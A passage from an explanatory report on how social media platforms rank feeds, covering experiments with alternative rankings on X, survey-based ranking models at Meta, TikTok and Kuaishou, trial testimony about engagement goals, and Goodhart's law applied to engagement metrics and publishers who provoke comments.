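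Diverse Approval came closest to ranking by stated preferences. A language model estimated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post. A post needed at least 3 from both to pass, so one with scores of 5 and 2 failed. This rule avoids the bias toward the reader's own side that appeared in the rebuilt Twitter feeds. But the model was guessing the views of two average partisans, the person using the feed was not asked, and the team did not systematically check the scores. Diverse Approval did not significantly reduce hostility, and it reduced time on X.

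Across the five alternatives, people spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. Stray and colleagues call the effects on engagement small and sometimes positive. A company might not consider them small, since 22 seconds is about 1.2% of the time for someone who spends 30 minutes a day on Facebook, and YouTube's engineers once looked for gains in watch time as small as 0.2%. The increase on X is more surprising because it suggests that X's own ranking did not maximize time on the site, at least for people using it on a computer.

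The extension could not change feeds on phones, where most people use social media, so a platform that adopted these rankings might see larger effects. The researchers also expect people who post to write more constructively if a platform rewards them for it. Their experiment, like the 2020 election experiments on Facebook and Instagram, changed too few people's feeds to test this.

Authors might also learn to score well with the software without becoming more constructive. Before the experiment, the team dropped a classifier meant to detect nuance because it mostly detected long comments. If a platform had ranked by that score, people could have raised it by writing longer comments, much as a long insult counted as a "significant" comment under Facebook's five-token rule.

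A third experiment compared X's algorithm with chronological order instead of testing a new ranking. According to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds X's 'For You' Algorithm Skews Exposure Right*, researchers assigned 4,965 active American users to one feed or the other for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithm increased engagement and moved people's political priorities toward those of Republicans, but did not significantly change hostility between parties.

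### What the 2023 audit shows about X today

X has since replaced the ranking system that Milli and colleagues audited. Twitter published parts of the old system a few weeks after their survey. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from New York University's research center CSMaP, notes that a predicted reply that the tweet's author would then answer counted as much as 75 predicted retweets. By early 2026, X was using a model based on Grok, its sister company xAI's language model, to predict what each person would do. xAI's *x algorithm* states that the company removed all hand-designed features, but the final score is still a weighted combination of predicted engagements.

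The weights have changed too. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in August 2026 X's code gave about 20 points for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. A predicted reply was worth 10 predicted likes, down from 27 in 2023. This should weaken the reward for posts that start arguments, though the effect also depends on how often the new model predicts replies.

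X also gives a large penalty to posts that people are likely to mark "not interested." Mick, a user who read the December 2026 code, puts the penalty at 55.72 points in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, equal to almost 79 likes at the current weight. This signal resembles the "See less often" button, but Milli, Belli and Hardt used that button to work out how much a reply should count, whereas X subtracts points from the post. Mick also found labels that would remove the points for predicted replies from posts that fish for replies, but could not confirm that X had switched this on.

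Newer research suggests that part of the 2023 pattern lasted. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compared X's algorithmic feed with its feed of followed accounts and found that the algorithm showed more toxic, polarizing and political posts. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied the feeds of 715 American users who had completed a survey about their values, and found that the algorithm favored posts that conflicted with those values. *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) attributes this to people arguing with posts they dislike, which the system treats as interest. This gives reason to doubt that a reply in the main feed is as strong a sign of value as the 93% estimate for notifications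 suggests.

X may have changed again since then. In August 2026, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, had said recommendations of rage bait had fallen to about a tenth of their earlier level. No published data supports his figure.

The 2023 audit is still good evidence that ranking by engagement can favor angry political posts that users don't want, though its exact figures describe Twitter during two weeks in February 2023. The AI agents in the newer audit had no preferences of their own to report, and Epstein and colleagues compared posts with people's general values rather than asking people whether they wanted to see each post. It is therefore unknown whether X's users now want the political posts it chooses for them.

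## Survey models inside ranking systems, 2023 to 2026

Platforms that rank by survey answers have to predict most of those answers. At the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, staff from five of the seven platforms said they already used item-level surveys, and several had built models to predict the responses.

Those predictions can be weak. One platform put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at about 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It said better results were possible in some cases. At a correlation of 0.2, the predictions account for only 4% of the variation in answers. If predictions and answers both follow bell curves, the model would pick the higher-rated of two random videos about 56% of the time.

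A feed chooses from hundreds of candidates, so even a weak model can help. If the platform picked the top tenth of videos by predicted rating, their actual ratings would average about 0.35 standard deviations above the mean. This assumes that the correlation comes from differences between videos. Part of it may come from people who rate everything highly, and identifying those people doesn't help the platform choose videos for them.

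A model's accuracy could also vary by subject, for example between cats and politics, so a platform might need to collect extra answers where its predictions are poor. Several platforms reported that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but others did not, depending on the survey's wording and on whether the company counted views or sessions. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this in 2024. Meta has since published two accounts of its own survey models.

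### Meta's True Interest model

In January 2026 Meta described a survey model for Facebook Reels, its short-video service. Every day Meta asks randomly chosen viewers, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" They answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta converts the answers to yes or no, which makes them less noisy and easier to predict, but it hasn't published the cutoff. It also weights the answers to correct for who responds, as Google's researchers had done.

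Meta's research found that a match depends on audio, production style, mood and the viewer's motivation as well as the topic. Someone who loves baking might still say no to a baking video with blaring music.

The surveys collect thousands of answers a day, very little data for a system of this size. Meta therefore kept its main ranking model, which predicts many actions at once, and trained a small additional layer on the answers. The layer takes the main model's predictions as inputs, along with features of the viewer's behavior and the video. It estimates the probability that the viewer would be satisfied with how well the video matches their interests.

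In effect, the layer learns from the answers how much each predicted action counts as a sign of interest. If viewers often say no to videos that the main model predicts they will finish but not like or share, the layer learns that a predicted finish alone is weak evidence. These answers concern particular videos, whereas in 2017 Facebook asked people about comments and shares in general and gave each a fixed number of points. The layer still depends on the main model's predictions. If those are identical for two videos, only the added features can separate them.

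Meta uses the predictions at two stages. In the final stage, they are another input to the value function, which gives a modest boost to videos with high predicted interest and demotes those with low predicted interest. Earlier, when the system gathers candidates, Meta uses the predictions to revise its profile of each person's interests. It also trains the models that find candidates to imitate the survey layer, so a video with low predicted interest may never reach the final stage.

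Meta compared the layer with the rules it had previously used to guess people's interests. Precision, the share of the system's matches that viewers agreed with, rose from 48.3% with the old rules to 63.2% with the layer. Recall, the share of true matches that the system found, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%. Accuracy, the share of judgments that were correct, rose from 59.5% to 71.5%. These figures imply that about 39% of the videos were true matches. The table applies them to 1,000 videos.

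| | Older rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Identified as matches | 369 | 411 |
| Correctly identified | 178 | 260 |
| Wrongly identified | 191 | 151 |
| True matches missed | 215 | 133 |

The older rules were a weak baseline. A rule that rejected every video would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the older rules were. The new model is clearly better, although more than a third of the videos it identified as matches were not matches.

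In a live test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84%. If 30% of ratings had been high before, about 31.6% would be high afterward. Violations of Facebook's content rules fell by 0.34%. The ratings came from real viewers rather than from Meta's predictions. But if viewers were asked the same question that the model was trained on, as seems likely, their ratings can't show whether they were better off in other ways.

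Total engagement rose by 5.2%, much more than the 0.2% gains that YouTube's engineers once pursued. Meta doesn't define total engagement, and it doesn't say how long the test ran or which uses of the model it included. It reports that retention improved but gives no figure.

### A question about coming back

In *Retentive Relevance*, a paper published in 2026, Bakhshi, Nguyen and six other Meta researchers tried asking about retention directly. Their survey asked people how likely they were to come back to the app "to view more posts like this," with five possible answers from "very likely" to "very unlikely." The survey named the app, but the paper does not identify it.

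The researchers compared this question with two others, which they put to separate samples. One was the True Interest model's interest question, word for word, and the other was "Was this video worth your time?" Between December 2024 and January 2025 they collected about 199,000 answers in 18 countries. A survey could follow any recommended video, including one the person had skipped.

They then tested whether each answer helped predict if the person would come back the next day and watch more than a trivial number of videos. The baseline model used the person's activity that day and over the last 28 days, their response to the video, the video's topic, and their age group. The table gives the model's accuracy with and without each survey answer, and its AUC, which is the chance that it scores a random person who returned above a random person who didn't.

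| | Accuracy, everyone | AUC, everyone | Accuracy, people with little history | AUC, people with little history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No survey answer | 78.0% | 0.830 | 73.0% | 0.630 |
| Likely to return | 83.0% | 0.860 | 76.0% | 0.700 |
| Worth your time | 78.0% | 0.828 | 73.2% | 0.632 |
| Matches your interests | 78.2% | 0.838 | 73.1% | 0.635 |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. Among people with little history, answering "very likely" raised the predicted chance of return by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment did. Answers about whether a video was worthwhile or matched the person's interests did not significantly improve on what the company could already predict from behavior.

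This can be true even though Meta reported that ranking by predicted interest improved retention. A person's answer about one video may barely predict whether they return the next day, while a feed with hundreds of better-matched videos may still bring people back. An answer can also predict return very well even if showing more of the same videos would not cause anyone to return.

### Boosts and demotions

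To use the new question in ranking, the researchers trained a logistic regression model to predict how any viewer would answer it about any video. They counted "likely" and "very likely" as positive and the two "unlikely" answers as negative, and left out neutral answers because including them made the model less accurate. The model's inputs include predicted engagement, information about the video and signs of negative feedback.

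With p as the predicted probability of a positive answer, the rule for adjusting a video's score is

- if p > 0.76, add α
- if p < 0.38, subtract β · (0.38 − p)
- otherwise, leave the score unchanged

The boost is the same for every video above the upper threshold, while the demotion grows as p falls. Meta hasn't published α or β. The invented scores below use α = 0.05 and β = 0.5.

| | Original score | p | Adjustment | Final score |
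|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prank clip | 0.48 | 0.20 | −0.09 | 0.39 |
| Football highlights | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Drumming lesson | 0.40 | 0.80 | +0.05 | 0.45 |

The adjustments reverse the order, though the drumming lesson would have received no boost if its p had been 0.75. The researchers chose the upper threshold so that people would give a positive answer for about 80% of boosted videos. They accepted 60% for demotions, so roughly four in ten demoted videos could be ones the viewer would have come back for.

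In a 14-day A/B test, sessions per user rose by 0.030, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.056. Reported content fell by 1.36, negative feedback by 1.527 and "not interested" responses by 2.6. The like rate rose by 0.169, and the skip rate fell by 0.188.

Bakhshi and colleagues call all of these changes percentage points, but the column heading in their results indicates percent changes. Percent makes more sense for sessions per user, which is a count. On that reading, the change produced about one extra session for every 3,300, less than half the gain in sessions that Instagram could no longer detect after about eight weeks.

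### A measure of value, or retention under another name

The case for treating the question as a measure of value starts from the idea that people return to what they find useful. Mark Zuckerberg defended this idea in a Los Angeles courtroom in February 2026, calling it a "basic assumption" that "if something is valuable, people will use it more" (Education Week, 2026).

Some of the results suggest that the return question captures value to users. Average answers to it for a type of video had a correlation of 0.63 with answers to "worth your time" and 0.58 with answers about interests. The return question was closer to "worth your time" for learning, motivation and do-it-yourself videos, and closer to interest for videos about celebrities, technology and fashion, so it seems to measure different kinds of value in different kinds of video. The drop in complaints also suggests that the new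 ranking removed videos people disliked, though this is less surprising because the model's inputs included signs of negative feedback.

But the question asks people to predict their behavior, not to say what they want. Someone who is trying to quit an app but expects to fail should honestly answer "very likely." That answer is closer to a revealed preference reported in advance than to what economists would call a stated preference for the app.

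The question also combines two subjects, the post and the platform. Someone who opens the app every morning out of habit might answer "very likely" after both a drumming lesson and a prank clip, while someone about to delete it might answer "very unlikely" after both. Their answers would correctly predict who returns tomorrow but wouldn't help choose a video for either of them. The live results suggest that real answers vary with the video, since skips and complaints fell. But they don't show how much of the five-point gain in accuracy came from differences between videos and how much from differences between users. A third comparison question, asking how likely people were to return to the platform without mentioning any post, would have helped to separate the two.

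There are several possible reasons why "worth your time" failed to predict return. One video may be too small a part of someone's day to matter. Answers to this question tend to bunch near the top of the scale, as workshop participants had noticed, which leaves little variation for a model to use. The benefit of worthwhile videos might also take months to appear, as the benefit of Facebook's quality terms did. Or people may return to apps for reasons that have little to do with whether their time there was well spent.

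If the last explanation is right, choosing survey questions by how well they predict retention will favor those that reveal the least about regret. Facebook found in 2020 tests that "worth your time" was useful for reducing misinformation, a benefit unrelated to predicting whether people return. A company that kept only the questions that predict retention would lose that benefit.

Bakhshi and colleagues write that their results support the question as a signal of short-term return but "do not by themselves establish longer-run user value effects." They also note that the question concerns one recommendation at a time and misses the effect of a whole session, and they suggest surveys about sessions as a next step. The paper's ethics checklist mentions the risk of pursuing retention at the expense of well-being, but they don't address it in the discussion. For now, the evidence that the question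 predicts short-term retention is much stronger than the evidence that it measures value.

### Survey models at TikTok and Kuaishou

TikTok has used surveys mainly to find videos that people don't want. Its researchers describe two questionnaires in *USM*, one asking whether people liked a video and the other whether it is suitable for TikTok. Anyone who answers "no" or "only for 18+" to the second can choose a reason, for example that the video is violent, hateful, sexually suggestive or uninteresting.

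A single model predicts the probability of each unfavorable answer, and TikTok adds these predictions to the ranking formula, each with its own weight. Even for the satisfaction survey, the model learns to predict only "I don't like it" and treats the other two answers alike. The survey predictions can therefore help the system separate disliked videos from acceptable ones, but not find videos that people love.

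After TikTok launched the model, reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57% and survey answers calling a video inappropriate by 2.06%. The fall in reports and dislikes is useful evidence because people gave this feedback outside the survey. The researchers also ran a long-term test that withdrew one improvement to the model from some users, and estimated that the improvement had raised retention by 0.01%.

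TikTok's researchers also had trouble separating differences between people from differences between videos. They wanted to check how well the model ranked different videos for the same person, but people rarely answer surveys about several videos, so the researchers had to use likes, shares, dislikes and reports instead. They acknowledge that some people may answer surveys at random, which the model doesn't correct for.

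The Chinese short-video company Kuaishou collects even fewer answers. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes its survey question, "Are you satisfied with this video?" The question accompanies about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of the people who see it click on it, so the company gets less than one answer for every 10,000 views. It appears only after someone has watched for 7 seconds or reached the middle of the video, so the system gets no answers about videos that people abandon immediately.

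Meta and TikTok add predicted answers to a formula. Kuaishou uses the answers to train the main ranking model itself. Behavioral data would normally drown them out, so the engineers built a small separate network that learns from the surveys without disturbing what the main model has learned from behavior. They then use pairs of videos, one with a better survey answer than the other, to transfer the lesson. If the main model scores the better video *a* times as high as the other, and the survey network scores it *b* times as high, the penalty for that pair is

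L = log(1 + (b/a)^0.1)

This training step changes only *a*. If *a* is 1.2 and *b* is 2, the penalty is about 0.72. Raising *a* to 2 lowers the penalty to 0.69, so the main model learns to favor the video that satisfied people. The method adapts direct preference optimization, a technique for training language models on people's choices between pairs of answers.

In a seven-day test in two parts of the service, satisfied answers rose by 0.93% and 0.53%, and dissatisfied answers fell by 0.65% and 1.13%. Watch time rose by about half a percent in both. Li and colleagues interpret the extra time as a sign of lasting value. A week is too short to support this, and the extra time alone doesn't show whether people later regretted it.

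| System | What the survey asks | Effect on ranking | Reported change in retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| True Interest (Facebook) | Does the video match your interests? | Term in the final formula, and a guide for finding candidates | Improved, no figure |
| Retentive Relevance (Meta) | Will you return for more posts like this? | Fixed boost or growing demotion | +0.030% in sessions over 14 days |
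| USM (TikTok) | Did you like the video? Is it suitable? | Weighted terms for unfavorable answers | +0.01%, from one improvement to the model |
| EASQ (Kuaishou) | Are you satisfied with the video? | Training data for the main model | +0.042% and +0.043% on a seven-day measure |

The retention figures use different definitions and baselines, so they can't be used to rank the four questions. They do suggest that companies can add survey answers to ranking without losing users, at least over short periods. Satisfaction and retention both improved in every test, so none required a choice between them.

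### What Meta and YouTube told juries about their goals

When satisfaction and retention conflict, the outcome depends on the goal metric a company uses to approve changes. Trials over social media's effects on young people made some of these goals public in 2026. Neither side's account is neutral, because the plaintiffs' lawyers chose documents that would hurt the companies and executives had reasons to describe their goals favorably.

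Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026) describes a 2015 email in which Zuckerberg set Meta a goal of increasing time spent by 12% the following year. According to Lee's *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’* (2026), he agreed in a deposition shown to a New Mexico jury that time had been "one of the major engagement goals" and said the company had focused on other metrics since sometime in 2017. That date fits Facebook's adoption of MSI in November 2017.

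Later documents make the break with time-spent goals look less complete. The Los Angeles jury saw a 2022 list of "milestones" that projected average daily use of Instagram rising from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026, or just under 5% a year. According to KQ2, jurors also saw a document in which Adam Mosseri, now head of Instagram, wrote that his "stretch goal" was to get on track to pass TikTok in time spent. Daily Journal reported that Zuckerberg called time spent a "proxy" for whether people find the platform valuable. YouTube had made much the same argument for watch time in 2012.

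A decision to block a change is better evidence of a company's priorities than a milestone, which may be a forecast that nobody has to meet. George Volichenko, a former data scientist on Instagram's well-being team, testified in Oakland that his team had wanted to turn on a "take a break" reminder automatically for younger teenagers. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature* that leadership refused because "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable." Volichenko meant the metrics for how long and how often people use Meta's products. He worked on the team in 2022 and 2023, years after the company had, by Zuckerberg's account, moved on from time spent.

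The default setting mattered a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document from another court case about a different feature, which hides like counts. According to the document, only 0.72% of people used the feature when they had to turn it on, but 35% left it on when it was the default. Meta did make the break reminder a default for teenagers after it introduced separate teen accounts in 2024, which counts against the idea that core metrics always take priority.

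Instagram's current goal may be to get teenagers to come back more often. In August 2026 its top data scientist told a Tennessee jury that the company wanted to increase teenagers' sessions, not their time in the app, but admitted that their time had been rising, according to Law360's *Instagram Wants Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told*. Sessions were also the retention measure in the test of the return question. A team with this goal would have reason to launch a survey model that increased teenagers' sessions, whether or not they were glad they had returned.

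There is less new evidence about YouTube. According to Dawn (2026), Cristos Goodrow testified in Los Angeles that YouTube is "not designed to maximize time" but to give people the most value. Channels TV (2026) reported that he also said YouTube would regard relentless scrolling as a failure. His account is consistent with Google's published research on rewarding predicted satisfaction. The plaintiff's lawyer responded with documents showing that engagement was a priority and cited the billion-hour goal, though that goal ended in 2016. Neither report describes a document showing how YouTube now weighs satisfaction against watch time.

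The Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming the plaintiff and awarded her $6 million. Both companies have appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The verdict was about harm to one young woman, so it doesn't show which metrics the companies use to approve changes today.

### What a mandatory holdout would require

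Regulators could get better evidence by requiring platforms to keep a holdout for a year or more after a major ranking change and publish the results. Large companies can already do this, since they use holdouts to judge their own teams. Deciding what to measure is harder, because a company that chose the outcome could report sessions, or a survey question it had selected because the answers predict sessions.

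Broad questions about well-being need very large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.03 standard deviations, a company would need about 17,000 completed surveys per group. If 2% of people responded, it would have to ask roughly 870,000 people per group. Facebook and YouTube could manage this, but a small platform could not, so a rule of this kind would make sense only for the largest companies.

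Narrower survey questions are more practical. Workshop participants said that platforms could reduce teenagers' unwanted contact from strangers but found it hard to improve general well-being. Meta has regularly asked users whether they experienced bullying, misinformation and other problems in the past seven days. In 2020 Instagram compared such reports with those from a holdout group that had not received its recent changes, and found that the changes had made bullying less severe but no less common. Data on sessions and watch time would not have shown this difference.

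The results would also need to cover different groups separately, because an average change of 1% could come from a 10% change among a tenth of users. The holdout would still miss most of the effect of creators changing what they make. Regulators would also have to allow exceptions for urgent safety fixes, since users kept on an older system for a year could otherwise be exposed to a known danger.

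## Why value metrics were gamed

Clicks, watch time and MSI all illustrate Goodhart's law, but they failed in different ways, and a fix for one kind of failure may not help with another. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing items with high scores also chooses items with large errors | Videos whose predicted rating is too high |
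| Extremal | The measure tracked the goal in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones | Weights based on friends' posts, applied to viral public posts |
| Causal | An organization raises the measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal | A feature that produces thousands of one-character comments |
| Adversarial | People with other aims respond to the measure | Publishers who provoke arguments to gain reach |

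The variants often occur together, and MSI probably suffered from all four.

### Errors in high scores

One platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual survey answers. At that correlation, videos that score two standard deviations above average on predicted satisfaction should average only 0.4 standard deviations above average on actual satisfaction.

The result follows from Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model. Let G be a viewer's actual satisfaction with a video, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score M equals G plus an error ε, which has a mean of 0 and a variance of σ² and is independent of G:

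M = G + ε

correlation(M, G) = 1 / √(1 + σ²)

A correlation of 0.2 requires σ² = 24, so M has a variance of 25 and a standard deviation of 5. If G and ε both follow bell curves, the expected satisfaction of a video with score m is

E[G | M = m] = m / (1 + σ²) = m / 25

A video two standard deviations above average has a score of 10, of which 10/25, or 0.4 points, is expected to be satisfaction and the other 9.6 points error.

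The calculation assumes normal distributions and independent errors. It also assumes that the correlation is as strong among top-scoring videos as among the rest, that nobody makes videos differently because of the score, and that the whole correlation comes from differences between videos, not between viewers.

Under these assumptions, error makes the results disappointing but not harmful. Choosing videos that score three standard deviations above average instead of two still raises expected satisfaction from 0.4 to 0.6. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, describes this as the easiest variant to beat, because Bayes' rule shows how much to discount each score. Suppose a new video scores 2.5 standard deviations above average, but predictions for new videos have a correlation of only 0.1 with actual answers, so its expected satisfaction is 0.25. An established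 video that scores 1, where the correlation is 0.4, has an expected satisfaction of 0.4 and should rank higher.

A few very large errors can do more damage. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the same equation with other distributions of error. If very large errors are sufficiently more common than very large values of the goal, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores.

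A simpler example shows how stricter selection can make a feed worse. Suppose 99,900 posts have scores that track their value perfectly, while another 100, of average value overall, outscore them all because they start quarrels. The top 1,000 posts include the 900 best ordinary ones and average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean in value. The top 100 are all posts that start quarrels, so a platform that shows only those gives users posts that are no better on average than a random selection.

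Facebook's meaningful social interactions (MSI) score had no upper limit, so errors could be very large, and a few posts scored as high as a billion. YouTube's predicted star ratings can't exceed five, so no single error can be nearly as large.

### Weights outside their original range

Facebook based the weights in MSI partly on experiments and surveys about everyday feedback between users. According to a CNN report carried by KEYT, an internal document described the surveys as having "helped validate" and "fine tune" the company's data science findings. The same weights then helped determine how far public posts with thousands of comments spread.

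Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways a measure can fail in extreme cases, one of which is that its formula may be too simple. A fourth comment on someone's photo may encourage that person to post again, but there is no reason to expect the same benefit from the 16,000th. Yet MSI gave every long comment of the same type the same number of points.

The other possibility is that the relationship between comments and user value changes. Comments on a friend's photo come mostly from people who know each other, while comments on a publisher's post about race may come mostly from strangers arguing. The 0.3 multiplier for strangers reduced the weight of these comments but could never make them count against a post.

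Comments addressed to a publisher may not have counted toward MSI. But if only a tenth of the 16,000 comments on BuzzFeed's post about white people were long replies between strangers, those replies would have produced 14,400 points, 80 times as many as the family photo in the earlier example.

Cunningham and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg as writing in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, even when they later say they don't like them. An internal Facebook analysis in 2019 found that posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to be rated low quality by the company's own scoring system.

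Companies can't reliably measure the relationship between engagement and quality using only the posts people see. If a feed shows posts that are either very engaging or very good, the two will tend to look negatively related within the feed, even if they are unrelated among all posts. Workshop participants still thought there was often enough evidence of a real negative relationship, especially for political and health posts.

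### Actions with more than one meaning

MSI also did not distinguish friendly comments from hostile ones. People comment on things they value, but they also comment when provoked. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, provocation was an "ignored additional cause" of comments.

Suppose a friendly comment is worth +1 to the people involved and a hostile one is worth −1. If 90% of comments among friends are friendly, the average comment is worth 0.8, so it makes sense to give comments a positive weight in ranking. If only 20% of comments in a public argument are friendly, the average is −0.6, and each additional comment raises the post's score while, on average, making people worse off.

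Reducing the weight on one ambiguous action can increase the influence of another. In 2020 Facebook cut the weight on reshares to 1.5 but kept the weight on comments high. Arvind Narayanan, who wrote the Knight First Amendment Institute's guide to recommendation algorithms, thinks this may have given an even greater advantage to posts that provoked comments. Without later documents, outsiders can't tell whether it did.

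Users make their actions harder to interpret when they try to influence what an algorithm will show them next. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and Allen (2024) told some participants that an algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes, and others that it relied mainly on how long they looked at each item. The first group used likes and dislikes 1.9 times as much as the second. Nearly half the participants said they adapted their behavior in similar ways on real platforms. Some ignored things they liked because they didn't want too many similar recommendations, so the absence of a like can also be misleading.

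### Viewers with inconsistent preferences

Watch time is ambiguous because people may keep watching out of interest or out of temptation. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a host who refills a bowl of potato chips because a guest keeps eating them. The guest may be enjoying the chips or may wish the host would take them away.

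In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a more thoughtful one. After each item, the thoughtful self stays interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, the user can leave only when the latest item doesn't tempt the impulsive self. An item tempts the impulsive self with probability p, which the researchers call "moreishness."

While the thoughtful self is interested, each item is worth v on average. The same time spent elsewhere would be worth W. The expected number of items in a session, T, and its expected net value, S, are

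T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the period the user would choose on reflection. The second covers the extra items the user watches out of temptation, each of which subtracts W and adds no value. If S is negative, the thoughtful self doesn't open the app.

The table uses v = 3 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items watched | Net value |
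|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| More tempting | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 6 |
| Very tempting | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
| Extremely tempting | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the changes produce sessions of nine items, but one raises the net value to 18 and the other lowers it to 6. A platform that measures only session length can't tell the two changes apart.

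Retention also gives a company little warning that its product is losing value. With very tempting content, the session has lost 90% of its original value, but the user still comes back because the value is above zero. If the feed becomes slightly more tempting, the user quits. Retention would fall more gradually across many users with different alternatives, but a company could still reduce the value of its product for a long time before many people left. This weakens Zuckerberg's argument that people will use something more if it is valuable, because greater use does not necessarily mean greater value.

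Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the content that maximizes engagement is worse for users than the best available content, it must either be more moreish (create a stronger urge to keep going) or hold people's interest for longer while giving them less value per item. Their example of the second is a long series of instructional videos when one short video would be enough. Goodrow's ten-minute bow-tie video could have the same problem, even if nobody watches it compulsively.

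Even a few survey answers can help a platform tell these cases apart. If satisfaction rises with session length at first but falls among the longest sessions, the content is probably valuable but also moreish. A platform can also ask people how long they wanted to stay. In the table, someone who wanted five items but watched nine would report four unwanted ones. Minimizing unwanted use would be a poor goal, however, because people who never open the app also have no unwanted use.

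The model is based on the assumption that the thoughtful self's judgment is what the user really wants, and that assumption is itself a value judgment. The model also describes one user at a time, so it helps explain regret about late-night YouTube viewing but not the effects of MSI on publishers or political debate.

### When provocation pays

A simple model shows how the weight on comments can change what a publisher makes. Suppose the publisher can make either a useful post or a provocative one. Of the people who see the useful post, 8% like it and 0.5% write a long comment. For the provocative post, the figures are 3% and 1.5%. If a like is worth 1 and a comment is worth w, the scores are

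useful = 0.08 + 0.005w

provocative = 0.03 + 0.015w

Each post gets 1 million views times its score, and each view earns one cent. The provocative post also costs the publisher $1,000 in lost subscribers and advertising.

| Comment weight | Profit from useful post | Profit from provocative post |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $1,050 | $50 |
| 15 | $1,550 | $1,550 |
| 30 | $2,300 | $3,800 |

Provocation pays when the comment weight exceeds 15. In general, the threshold is

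w* = (a₁ − a₂ + k) / (c₂ − c₁)

where a₁ and a₂ are the like rates of the useful and provocative posts, c₁ and c₂ are their comment rates, and k is the cost of provocation in units of score. Here k is 0.1, because $1,000 is what the publisher earns from a score of 0.1.

A publisher with no reputation to lose has a k of zero and a threshold of 5, which may help explain why anonymous pages run from Kosovo and Macedonia pursued engagement so freely. Filtering comments could be an alternative to lowering the weight. If a filter excluded half the comments on provocative posts, the threshold for a publisher with a reputation to protect would rise from 15 to 60, and that publisher would go back to useful posts even at Facebook's 2018 weight of 30.

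Competition makes the pressure stronger. Suppose two such publishers share 1 million views in proportion to their scores, with a comment weight of 30. If both make useful posts, each earns $5,000. If one switches to provocation, it earns about $5,760 after its costs, and the other's income falls to about $3,240. The second publisher can then raise its income to $4,000 by switching too. Both now earn less than they did at the start, but neither would gain by switching back alone. Jonah Peretti described this kind of pressure at BuzzFeed, and political parties gave Facebook similar accounts. Narayanan also quotes a former social media producer as saying that Fox News intentionally posted divisive content to draw comments.

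Facebook rewarded publishers for posts that drew comments, and some found an easier way to get comments than making something people valued. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of response a cobra effect, after a story about colonial India in which British authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred the snakes to collect the reward.

Authors can also exploit a metric without making anything new, as people running pages from Kosovo and Macedonia did by reposting popular material. This matches a different adversarial case, in which people choose items knowing how someone else will later select among them.

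The publisher in this example has to choose between usefulness and provocation, but many creators combine quality with tricks. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who can invest in both. In the model, both increase engagement, but quality benefits users and tricks harm them. Users refuse any content that would leave them worse off than doing something else.

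Suppose a video's value to a viewer is 1 point plus its quality minus its tricks. Engagement equals quality plus tricks, and tricks take no effort to add. A creator with a quality of 3 can add 4 points of tricks before viewers refuse to watch, and one with a quality of 5 can add 6. The better video therefore has more tricks, and both leave viewers with a net value of zero. If the platform recommended videos at random, creators would gain nothing by adding quality or tricks, and viewers would get 1 point from a plain video.

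In the full model, too, engagement ranking can leave users worse off than random recommendations. It can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality, because creators respond differently to the two systems. In Twitter data, Immorlica and colleagues found the predicted positive relationship between quality and tricks. Derek Muller's defense of sensational titles for good science videos on YouTube fits this pattern.

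In the model, making tricks harder to use can lower the average quality of what people consume. This is probably because higher quality lets creators use more tricks without losing viewers, so they have less reason to improve quality when tricks are harder to use. The model assumes that users know how good something is before they consume it, which is unrealistic for clickbait. But it shows why a platform can't predict the effect of a new metric from the posts it already has.

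### Why A/B tests miss authors' adaptation

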